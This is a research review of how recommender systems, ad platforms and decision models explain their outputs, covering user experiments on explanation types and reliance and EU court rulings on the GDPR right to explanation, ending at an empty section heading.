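Orphanou and colleagues claim that "why" explanations fill the intention gap. This claim is easiest to check in recommender systems and online advertising, where operators have offered such explanations the longest. A shop tells a customer that it suggested a book because of an earlier purchase, and a social network tells a user that it showed an advertisement because of their interests. These explanations can help people choose well or correct the system, but they can also help the operator sell.

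Many "why" explanations are justifications. According to *Justification vs. Transparency*, operators often prefer these to describing the real mechanism because the algorithm is too complex to explain or because they want to protect its details. The same study distinguishes objective transparency, where the operator reveals the actual mechanism, from perceived transparency, where users feel they understand the mechanism, which can happen even if nobody has shown them how it works.

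### Seven aims that can conflict

Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that an explanation can serve. The examples in the right-hand column imagine a film service:

| Aim | What the explanation should do | What success might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | The user knows that similar viewers' ratings produced the suggestion |
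| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | The user removes a film that a guest watched |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | The user comes back to the suggestions next week |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | The user enjoys the film, or skips one they would have disliked |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | The user starts the film |
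| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | The user chooses in one minute instead of ten |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | The user likes browsing the suggestions |

A one-sentence explanation rarely serves all seven aims. "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose a film even if the system picked it because similar viewers liked it, so the explanation can be effective without being transparent. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of the mechanism it reveals. Listing many features helps people judge a film but slows them down.

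The conflict between persuasiveness and effectiveness matters most for the intention gap. If an explanation gets people to start films they then dislike, it has persuaded them without helping them. An effective explanation sometimes has to put people off, so it may need to mention an item's bad points.

Tintarev and Masthoff also ran four studies with short descriptions of films and cameras. Tailoring the descriptions to the features each person cared about made them less effective, contrary to what the researchers expected, although it may have made people more satisfied. An operator that measured only satisfaction could easily have kept the tailored descriptions, even though they helped people less.

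### Explanations that make people overrate things

In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker and co-authors compared many ways of explaining recommendations on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. One of the most persuasive was a bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film. In Jannach and colleagues' version, 23 of these people gave it four or five stars, seven gave three, and three gave one or two. Mentioning a favourite actor was also persuasive, though its effect varied a lot between people. But as Tintarev and Masthoff point out, the study measured persuasion, not whether people chose well.

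Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested the difference in 2005 with book recommendations. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The user sees only the explanation and rates the item.
2. The user tries the item, or learns enough about it to approximate trying it.
3. The user rates it again.

The measure is the first rating minus the second. If someone gives a book five stars based on the explanation and three stars afterwards, the difference is +2, and the explanation has made them overrate the book. A difference of zero means the explanation gave them an accurate impression. An average of zero can hide errors, because one person's +2 and another's −2 cancel out, so researchers also need to check whether the two sets of ratings correlate.

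Gedikli and co-authors applied this procedure to ten kinds of explanation in a 2014 study with 105 people, which Jannach and colleagues describe. Participants rated films from the explanations alone, then rated them again with full details and a trailer, without knowing that they were the same films. Stating how many other users had given a film at least four stars caused the most overrating. With tag clouds, which show a film's features as a group of keywords, the average difference between the two ratings was close to zero and the ratings were strongly correlated, but people took significantly longer to decide.

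A trailer is an advertisement, so even the second ratings may have been too high. The ranking of the explanations still gives little reason to hope that operators will choose helpful ones, because a count of good ratings is easy to produce and makes people keener on the film. But persuasion serves the operator only up to a point. Jannach and colleagues expect users who keep getting poor recommendations to stop relying on them, or even to leave the platform.

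### Borrowing a reason from a simpler system

Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira, in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, describe a way to produce justifications for any black-box recommender. One of the black boxes in their study uses matrix factorisation. Training gives each user a short list of numbers *p* and each film a list *q* of the same length, and the system calculates how well they match:

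score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Training derives these numbers from a table of which users rated which films. They have no names, so "your seventh number is high" would mean nothing to a viewer. The method finds a more readable reason elsewhere:

1. The black box picks a film for the user.
2. Six simple recommenders each score that film. One compares its cast, director and genre with those of films the user liked, another looks at what similar users watched, and another checks its popularity.
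3. The program keeps only the recommenders whose score passes a threshold that the researchers set by hand. The popularity recommender, for example, passes only the 50 most popular films.
4. The program shows the user the reason that goes with one of the remaining recommenders. In the study it chose at random, because the six scores use different scales.
5. If none of them passes, the user reads: "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you."

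One of the simple recommenders measures how far the audiences of two films overlap:

similarity = people who watched both / people who watched at least one

If 1,000 people watched film A, 800 watched film B and 600 watched both, then 1,200 watched at least one, and the similarity is 600/1,200, or 0.5. If this score passes the threshold, the program can recommend B to someone who liked A, with the explanation that many people who like A also like B.

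Suppose the program tells a user that it recommended a film because of the director, whose other films the user has liked. The facts about the director are right, but the black box has no data on directors, so the user is left with a false belief about why the film was recommended. They may look for a way to make the system ignore that director, which this black box cannot do. "You have liked other films by this director" would help the user choose just as well, and it would be true. The researchers instead used the phrase "was recommended to you because", which claims a cause.

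Shmaryahu and colleagues report that 65 per cent of the recommendations had at least one such explanation other than popularity. They call this fidelity, but it measures how often a simple recommender produces the same recommendation as the black box, not whether the two produce it for the same reasons.

The explanations were tested on 207 people, mostly engineering students. Films with a personal explanation got higher ratings than films with only a popularity message or the default sentence. But the pattern was similar when an explanation was available and the user hadn't seen it, so the films with personal explanations may simply have been better recommendations. When people had to click to see an explanation, they did so for only 24 per cent of films, or 14 per cent if the opening words were already visible.

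In a questionnaire afterwards, participants said an explanation should above all be easy to understand, and also accurate, convincing and short. The only property they didn't consider important was a full account of the mechanism. This supports the view that most viewers don't want a white-box explanation of a film suggestion. It supports justifications less strongly, because participants never saw an account of the mechanism to compare them with. Participants also wanted accuracy, but they couldn't tell from the wording of the justifications that the black box had used different data.

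### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

An outsider usually can't check an explanation because only the operator knows the real reason. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues solved this problem by placing ads on Facebook and choosing the targeting themselves. They then compared that targeting with what Facebook told the people who saw the ads.

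Three processes determine which advertisements a user sees. Facebook infers attributes such as an interest in electronic music, an advertiser selects the attributes of the people it wants to reach, and an auction matches advertisements to users, partly by how much each advertiser bids. The explanation behind the button covered only the advertiser's selection, so it left out the auction, through which Facebook earns its money.

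A browser extension collected 26,173 advertisements with their explanations from 35 users, and 96 of the researchers' own campaigns reached at least one of these users. In 79 campaigns the researchers required users to have two or three attributes, but Facebook's explanations always showed just one. When the attributes were of the same type, Facebook showed the most common. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it showed video games. The rarer attribute would usually have better explained why the advertiser picked the user. When the types differed, age group and other demographic attributes took precedence over interests, and behaviour came last.

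This rule also lets advertisers hide sensitive targeting. They can add an attribute that almost everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, and the explanation may mention only that. According to the news site Quartz, Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews advertisements before they appear. But this review doesn't help users who see an honest advertiser's advertisement, because they still learn only one of several reasons it was shown to them.

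Some explanations also included criteria that the advertiser had not chosen. In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location, yet Facebook told every user that the advertiser might want to reach people in that user's location. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook introduced it with "there may be other reasons", and they don't think Facebook did it on purpose. Their volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives, so the study shows that the explanations could fail but doesn't establish exactly how Facebook selected the attributes.

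Facebook also had a page that listed the interests it had inferred about each user. For 97 per cent of these interests, it explained the inference only vaguely. It might tell a user that they had clicked on a related advertisement, without saying which one. A user who wanted to prevent such inferences couldn't tell what to avoid.

### When the platform chooses the audience

The advertiser's choices now explain less than they did in 2018. Meta, Facebook's owner, has introduced AI tools that find an audience, so an advertiser no longer has to specify interests. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 people. For 67 per cent of advertisements for local services, such as property listings or events, the explanation listed only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States.

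Such an explanation may accurately describe the advertiser's choices, but the advertiser chose almost nothing. Meta decided to show the advertisement to this person rather than another adult in the country, and the list of advertiser choices doesn't cover that decision. Castleman and Korolova could not tell which advertisements had used the AI tools, so their account of the cause remains a hypothesis. In 2023 Meta added a section on the user's own activity, but it comes from machine learning models similar to those that help select advertisements, so users cannot check it either.

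The researchers also tested a control. Facebook tells users that if they choose "See less" for a topic, they will get fewer advertisements about it. Randomly chosen participants did this for parenting or body weight control, and the others did nothing. These were the average shares of related advertisements before the change and about a week after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
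| Parenting, no change | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, no change | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant for either topic. The control may still have had an effect, since both comparisons lean in its favour and only 74 people used it, each submitting seven or eight advertisements per round. The researchers had also asked people who saw no related advertisements to visit relevant companies' websites, which may explain why some shares rose. Anyone who chose "See less" for body weight and then saw more such advertisements would reasonably conclude that the control didn't work, and the explanations rarely gave a reason.

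### What users can see in 2026

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn for anything that tells users about an algorithmic decision. They recorded 210 examples, including labels, short reasons, settings and notices about moderation:

| Subject | Examples | Visible beside the item | Linked to a history, log or archive | Offers a way to contest |
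|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and integrity | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Users therefore get the least help with the feed itself. To learn why a post is there, they usually have to open a menu (typically two actions) or go to the settings (four). Across all 210 examples, 41 per cent gave a reason and only 13 per cent described the mechanism. Controls were more common than information about what they do, and just 9 per cent of examples stated how widely a choice would apply or how long it would last. Guo and Wei did not test whether the reasons were true. Platforms also show different versions of their apps to different users, so the percentages describe what Guo and Wei saw on their own screens.

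Published ranking code could in principle reveal more, but few platforms offered much of it when Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) reviewed the possibilities in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*. They warned that even the central ranking formula would explain little without data on what people do on the platform. For example, the weights that Twitter published the following year don't show how many argumentative posts a given user will see, because that also depends on what other people post and on the model's estimate of how likely the user is to reply.

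The weights don't reveal Twitter's goal either, since the ranking would be the same whether the company valued conversation or wanted people to stay and see more advertisements. Stray and colleagues suggest that platforms also document which kinds of content they promote or demote, and they mention proposals for a public log of major changes. Outside auditors, whom the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to use, could check whether such documents are accurate.

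### Short reasons that people can act on

The best argument for short "why" explanations is that they help users correct mistakes. Suppose someone buys a toy as a present and an online shop starts recommending baby products. Jannach and colleagues describe how Amazon labels some suggestions "Because you bought" and lets customers decide whether it should keep using that purchase. The customer can see that the toy prompted the suggestions and fix the mistake in seconds. A diagram of the recommender's neural network would be much less useful, and Jannach and colleagues doubt that even a plain account of its general strategy would help much.

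This works only if the purchase influenced the suggestion. If the shop had taken the reason from a simpler recommender, removing the toy might change nothing. A justification that isn't the real reason can still help people decide whether they want an item, but it is a poor basis for correcting the system. In a review of more than 200 papers on explanations, Nunes and Jannach found only seven that focused on letting users correct the system.

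Corrections narrow part of the intention gap by giving the system more accurate information about what the user wants, but they don't change the operator's goal. A feed can use that information and still rank posts for engagement.

### The interests of sellers and platforms

Imagine an outdoor shop that ranks products by expected profit, which is the chance of a sale multiplied by the profit on it. A customer who recently bought a tent is looking at two pairs of boots:

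| | Chance of a sale | Profit per sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots A | 10% | €4 | €0.40 |
| Boots B | 6% | €10 | €0.60 |

The shop puts boots B first and adds "because you bought a tent". The purchase did raise the chance of a sale, so the reason is true. But the same reason applies equally to boots A, which the customer is more likely to want. Boots B come first only because the shop earns more on them, and the explanation leaves that out.

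Explaining why one item ranked above another can reveal the operator's preferences. In *Comparative Explanations for Recommendation*, Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a listener asks a music service why it ranked one jazz track above another by the same artist. The service replies that it prefers to promote artists' newer work. This answer describes the service's preference rather than the listener's taste, and the listener could then ask why the service promotes newer work. Producing such answers would require access to the ranking calculation.

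Varasteh and colleagues also want explanations for the people who supply the items, whom researchers have largely ignored. A musician might ask why the service recommends one of their songs and not another, or why a song reaches one group of listeners and not another. Varasteh and colleagues cite studies in which most musicians wanted more transparency, and YouTube creators wanted to know how their creative choices affect a video's success. Such explanations could serve suppliers without serving the audience. Creators who learn that the system favours shorter videos have a reason to make them, even if viewers would prefer longer ones.

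Stray and colleagues argue that platforms should tell customers when they give priority to their own brands or partners. The outdoor shop would then have to say something like "we rank these boots first because we earn more on them". The shop has little reason to volunteer this, since a customer who reads it may buy boots A instead, which would earn the shop 6 euros less.

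## What happens when people are given each kind of explanation?

Researchers can test whether explanations help people by showing them different explanations of the same system and comparing the results. They can measure whether people can predict what the system will do (tested understanding) or only believe they can (felt understanding). They can also measure whether people trust the system more, like the explanation, or follow the system's advice more often, which can make their decisions better or worse. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and harm another.

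### Five displays of one admissions formula

Cheng and colleagues used their admissions model to compare white-box and black-box explanations. In August 2018 they recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups used an interface that was either white-box or black-box and either fixed or interactive. The fifth, a control group, saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considers. The results cover 199 people, about 70 per cent of whom said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

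Everyone then answered 12 quiz questions, with a bonus for correct answers. In most of them, people had to predict a decision or say which change would help an applicant most. Three were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. People could work out the effect of "Unnamed Attribute 1" only from what they had seen in the interface, whereas most would guess that better grades help an applicant even if they had learned nothing from it.

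The averages below add each group's reported difference to the control group's result:

| | Correct answers out of 12 | Felt understanding (1–7) | Extra minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | – | 4.5 |
| Black-box, fixed | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| White-box, fixed | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 |

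Cheng and colleagues report that white-box displays added about 1.1 correct answers and interactive ones about 2.1. The effects are smaller when calculated from the group averages. White-box displays beat black-box ones by 0.8 when fixed and 0.6 when interactive, while interaction added between 1.5 and 1.8. The reported figures appear to use a baseline that combines the control group with the fixed black-box group, so they partly measure the benefit of having any explanation. They also write that all four interfaces produced a significant improvement, but their results table doesn't mark the fixed black-box display's gain of 0.55 as significant.

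People who could see how every attribute added up to the score still got only half the answers right on average. Those who never saw the formula but could change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision did better. An operator could therefore keep its formula secret and still teach a good deal about how its model behaves to people who are willing to spend an extra five minutes.

The white-box displays did not make people feel they understood the algorithm better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have shown people how complicated the model was. Differences in how well people felt they understood the algorithm also did not match differences in their test scores. People with a bachelor's degree got about one more answer right but felt no more confident, while people with more technical experience felt they understood more but did not score higher.

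None of the interfaces changed trust. Two participants had objections that a better explanation of the formula would not answer. One thought the algorithm was probably reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision", and another wanted to put their case to an admissions officer in person.

### Exploring a car insurance price

Interaction did not have the same benefit in a later experiment. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested SHAP explanations of a car insurance price on 80 people with no expertise in AI or insurance. Several of the researchers worked for the insurer AXA. Participants had to advise Marianne, a fictional 43-year-old who wanted to understand her quote. Each attribute had a card showing how much it had raised or lowered her price.

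Some participants saw only these cards. Others also got context, which included advice on reading the cards, an insurance expert's note on why each attribute matters, and a statement that gender didn't affect the price. A third group could explore by reordering the cards and looking up the price for a different car or other values. A fourth group got the context and could also explore.

| | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1–6) |
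|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| Cards and exploration | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Cards and context | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| Cards, context and exploration | 15.1 | 4.8 |

Exploration made people more satisfied without improving their answers. Context also raised satisfaction, and its benefit for understanding narrowly missed statistical significance.

Bove and colleagues contrast their results with those of the admissions study and suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any openness pleases them. But the two studies also used different tests. In the admissions quiz, people predicted decisions about altered applicants, which the interactive interfaces had let them practise. In the insurance quiz, they judged whether statements were true, for example that an attribute affected Marianne's price or would probably affect someone else's differently. Trying other values helps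 less with such questions. The insurance participants also saw prices for changes to only one attribute at a time, while those in the admissions study could try any combination. Interaction may therefore help people predict a model's output without helping them interpret an attribution.

Designers may also value interaction more than users do. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), experts rated interactivity as a top criterion for explanations in decision support, but end users disagreed.

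### "How" and "why" together

*Justification vs. Transparency* studied a recommender for scientific papers that offered both kinds of explanation. The recommender compared a person's five main interests with keywords from each paper. Its "why" explanation highlighted the matching keywords, and its "how" explanation was a flow chart of the calculation, filled in with the person's data. Twelve students and researchers thought aloud while using the system and were then interviewed.

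Most of the 12 participants said that the "how" explanation made the system more transparent and increased their trust in it. But they preferred the "why" explanation for deciding whether to read a paper, and expected to use it more often. All 12 were satisfied with the "why" explanation, and eight with the "how". A chemical engineer asked what someone in that field was supposed to do with a flow chart. The study recommends showing "why" by default and "how" on request.

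This is a sensible design, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers warn against generalising from 12 people, and they did not test whether anyone understood the system. Someone may find a flow chart transparent without being able to predict what the recommender would do next.

In the doctoral thesis *Is explanation the cure?*, Wang (2026) measured both how well people felt they understood and how well they did when tested. One experiment with a film recommender compared a general description of how the system works, a reason for the particular suggestion, and both together. The combined version told people, for example, that AI had compared a film's features with their profile and found a 75 per cent fit. It produced the best results on both measures, and neither part did better than the other on its own. Even the combined version only sketched the process, so the result doesn't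 show how people would respond to a full white-box explanation.

The film experiment also tracked people's eye movements. People looked longer at the combined explanations, and those who looked longer understood more but did not trust the system more. Trust rose modestly when the combined explanation was plain text, but not when Wang added illustrations.

In a second experiment, with a news recommender, the combined explanation again improved understanding on average. Most of the benefit went to people who already had more knowledge of AI, better skills with it and a more positive attitude towards it, while others generally gained little. Cheng and colleagues found no such pattern for education or technical literacy, but with about 40 people in each group they could easily have missed one. If Wang's finding holds more widely, a lender that gives every applicant the same explanation will mainly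 help applicants who already know more about AI and so need the explanation less.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for either measure of understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that people's satisfaction with a counterfactual depended mainly on whether the change seemed feasible and whether they trusted the explanation, not on how fair they thought it was. A lender could therefore get good ratings for telling an applicant to pay off a small debt, even if the applicant thought the explanation unfair.

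### A disappointing grade

Many of these experiments involve people with nothing at stake, whereas a refused applicant has just had bad news. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course who had submitted an essay for other learners to grade. An algorithm combined these grades and corrected for graders who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate. Kizilcec randomly varied what people read alongside their grade:

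- With low transparency, they saw only the grade and a statement that it came from their peers.
- With medium transparency, they also read a short description of the correction and its purpose.
- With high transparency, they also saw the individual grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Everyone had also graded their own essay, and Kizilcec counted people as disappointed if that grade was more than two points above the one they received. The trust score, from 0 to 6, averages four ratings: how well people thought they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers.

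| | Trust if disappointed | Trust if not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium transparency | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High transparency | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With medium transparency, disappointed people trusted the system as much as everyone else did. Their trust fell back when they also saw the additional grades. Kizilcec suggests the extra detail may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the unwelcome result. People also felt they understood the system better with medium transparency than with high.

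The six groups averaged only about 17 people each. The gap closed partly because disappointed people's trust rose and partly because trust among the others was about half a point lower with medium transparency than with low, though Kizilcec found no reliable effect of transparency on the others. The medium explanation described the mechanism but also told people that the correction existed to remove graders' bias, so it was partly an explanation of the objective. Kizilcec thinks stating this purpose may have been necessary for the good response.

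The finding suggests that a lender could make a refusal easier to accept by briefly explaining the fair procedure behind it, but it doesn't show that the explanation helps the applicant. The study measured trust without checking whether the disappointing grades were right, and an applicant who accepts a mistaken refusal is worse off than one who contests it.

Too much detail has other drawbacks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied. But it also cites a study in which people felt more trust when they had highly detailed explanations and understood the whole process. The right amount of detail probably depends partly on whether people can use it.

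### Following good and bad advice

Loan officers, doctors and other professionals use a model's output as advice, so for them the important outcome is how good their decisions are. Suppose a credit model gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A loan officer follows 70 per cent of its recommendations but is no better than chance at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Adding explanations then persuades the officer to follow 90 per cent, again without any ability to tell them apart:

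| | Follows 70% of advice | Follows 90% of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 62 | 74 |

The officer makes better decisions overall but catches only a third as many of the model's mistakes. If the model were right in only 40 cases, the same change would reduce right decisions from 46 to 42. A rise in accuracy may therefore come from persuasion rather than better judgement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier research for studying only over-reliance, where people follow wrong advice, and for not comparing people's choices with those they would have made unaided.

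Existing studies have mixed results. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), another review, cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, correct or not, and a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some situations.

White-box explanations can help people do better on tests of how well they understand a model, yet make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either few or many features, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People who saw a visible model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at correcting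 the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Attributions also failed to help users in a study of financial advice. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) studied an automated adviser that recommends life insurance plans and gives explanations based on the customer's characteristics, like those French customers might receive. Compared with no explanation, these improved neither people's understanding nor their ability to tell when to rely on the advice. When the explanations took the form of a conversation, people trusted the recommendations more, sometimes to their own detriment, but a company that sells the plans could see the added trust as a success.

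The largest synthesis covers many tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average performance of people with AI − average performance of the comparison) / standard deviation

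People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

It did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. With bird photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

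Their average includes many kinds of explanation, and the results varied widely between experiments, so some explanations may help while others do harm. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that heat maps showing what the AI had responded to clearly helped two groups of experts who inspected images, factory workers looking for defects and radiologists reading chest X-rays. An expert can check a marked spot against the image itself, but an attribution for income is harder to check. Tests on other tasks have been less encouraging. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) compared five explanation interfaces, including LIME and SHAP, with 180 people and found modest benefits and no single best design.

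An earlier meta-analysis seems more favourable. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), it covered 44 studies from nine papers and found that people performed better overall with help from explainable AI. It is unclear whether the explanations or the AI's advice caused the improvement, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people generally perform better with AI than alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason why explanations so often fail. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that people typically worked through about 30 cases in one session without learning the right answers. They therefore couldn't find out when the AI tended to be wrong, and an explanation gave them no way to check. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback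 on the outcome.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they also had feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but it rests on only 24 results, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Even so, Berger and colleagues have identified feedback as a plausible condition under which explanations may start to help.

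Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and lending has this problem. A loan officer may wait three years for feedback on an approved loan and gets none on a refused one. The refused applicant is in an even weaker position, with only one decision to learn from.

### Explaining what the News Feed is for

Most of these experiments took the system's purpose for granted, but Rader and colleagues included it in their experiment on Facebook's News Feed, which compared "what", "how", "why" and "objective" explanations. All four made people more aware of how the feed works and helped them judge whether it is biased and whether they can control what they see. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct or its behaviour sensible and consistent.

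People understandably find it hard to judge whether a news feed is correct, because there is no agreed right answer. A lender can at least check a loan decision against whether the loan is repaid. To judge a feed, a person has to know what it is for and decide whether they accept that purpose.

This experiment comes closest to supporting the claim that "why" explanations fill the intention gap, but it doesn't establish the claim. All four kinds of explanation raised awareness, so the increase isn't evidence for "why" explanations in particular.

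None of the experiments described here measured the intention gap. Kizilcec measured the difference between the grade people expected and the one they received, which concerns a single result and not the system's goals. Schmude and colleagues recorded people's questions about intentions, but did not test whether the answers brought the system closer to what people needed. Zhang and colleagues summarise the outcomes listed in earlier reviews, which include understanding, trust, satisfaction, efficiency and task performance, but not a match between the user's needs and the system's goals.

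Researchers could directly test whether explanations narrow the gap by building on a study by Milli and colleagues, who asked Twitter users which posts they wanted and compared the answers with what the algorithm chose, but didn't give anyone an explanation. Researchers could repeat the study, randomly give each user one of Rader's four kinds of explanation along with the platform's usual controls, and measure again two weeks later. If a user wanted five of their top ten posts at first and seven afterwards, the explanation would have helped to narrow the gap. If the user could now state the platform's goal correctly but still wanted only five, the explanation would have improved their understanding without narrowing the gap.

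## What explanation does the law require?

Laws in the European Union and the United States can require operators to explain how a system reaches its results, why it reached a particular result, or what the system is meant to achieve. Most European disputes concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

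Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. An operator may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request.

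In a 2023 judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid the duties that apply to automated decisions by buying its scores from another company and having its own staff issue the refusals.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have individual decisions explained. The preamble mentions such a right, but it only guides interpretation, and the binding articles don't use the word "explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that people had only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use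 their other rights, which in practice requires an explanation.

National courts mostly took a narrow view. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. Under those rulings, the invented lender would have to disclose the weights in its formula but not the refused applicant's own attributions. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought people should receive both.

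### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the company told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating the operator had acted on.

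An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told the customer enough. She sued again. This time the court appointed an expert, who proposed giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to each of her entries and the ranges of data that received the same value. She would also get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, to check that the information was accurate. The Viennese court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

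The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and the result. The operator must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. The operator must provide this explanation even when the model is complicated.

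Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because a complex formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. The court also ruled out a detailed description of every step. This is right for a network with thousands of weights, but less convincing for the lender's formula, which has three inputs and fits on one line. The court objected to the "mere communication" of a complex formula, so a lender could still give a simple one alongside an explanation in words.

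The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the court left the Viennese judges to decide whether one would be enough in this case. The explanation "An income of 60,000 euros would have secured the loan" mentions only one of the lender's three inputs, so the lender would probably also have to list the other two.

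The words "actually applied" make fidelity a legal requirement. A plausible justification that the system didn't use would not meet it, nor would a reason for a refusal that a language model invented. An explanation from a surrogate model is harder to judge, because the surrogate may differ from the real model in a particular applicant's case.

The judgment does not require the explanation to cover the operator's goal. Another part of Article 15 entitles people to know "the purposes of the processing", but a lender can usually meet this with a phrase such as "assessing creditworthiness". The private and public lenders compared earlier could both use that phrase, although they would decide differently about the same applicant.

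### Who decides what stays secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access to personal data where granting it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and can order full or partial disclosure.

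The customer's score contradicted the refusal, and she couldn't tell why without seeing the method. This procedure also lets a judge examine the method and check whether the company's explanation is true, even if the customer never sees the whole method. The CJEU added that the company had to explain the contradiction if the Viennese court confirmed it.

### A proposal to loosen the GDPR

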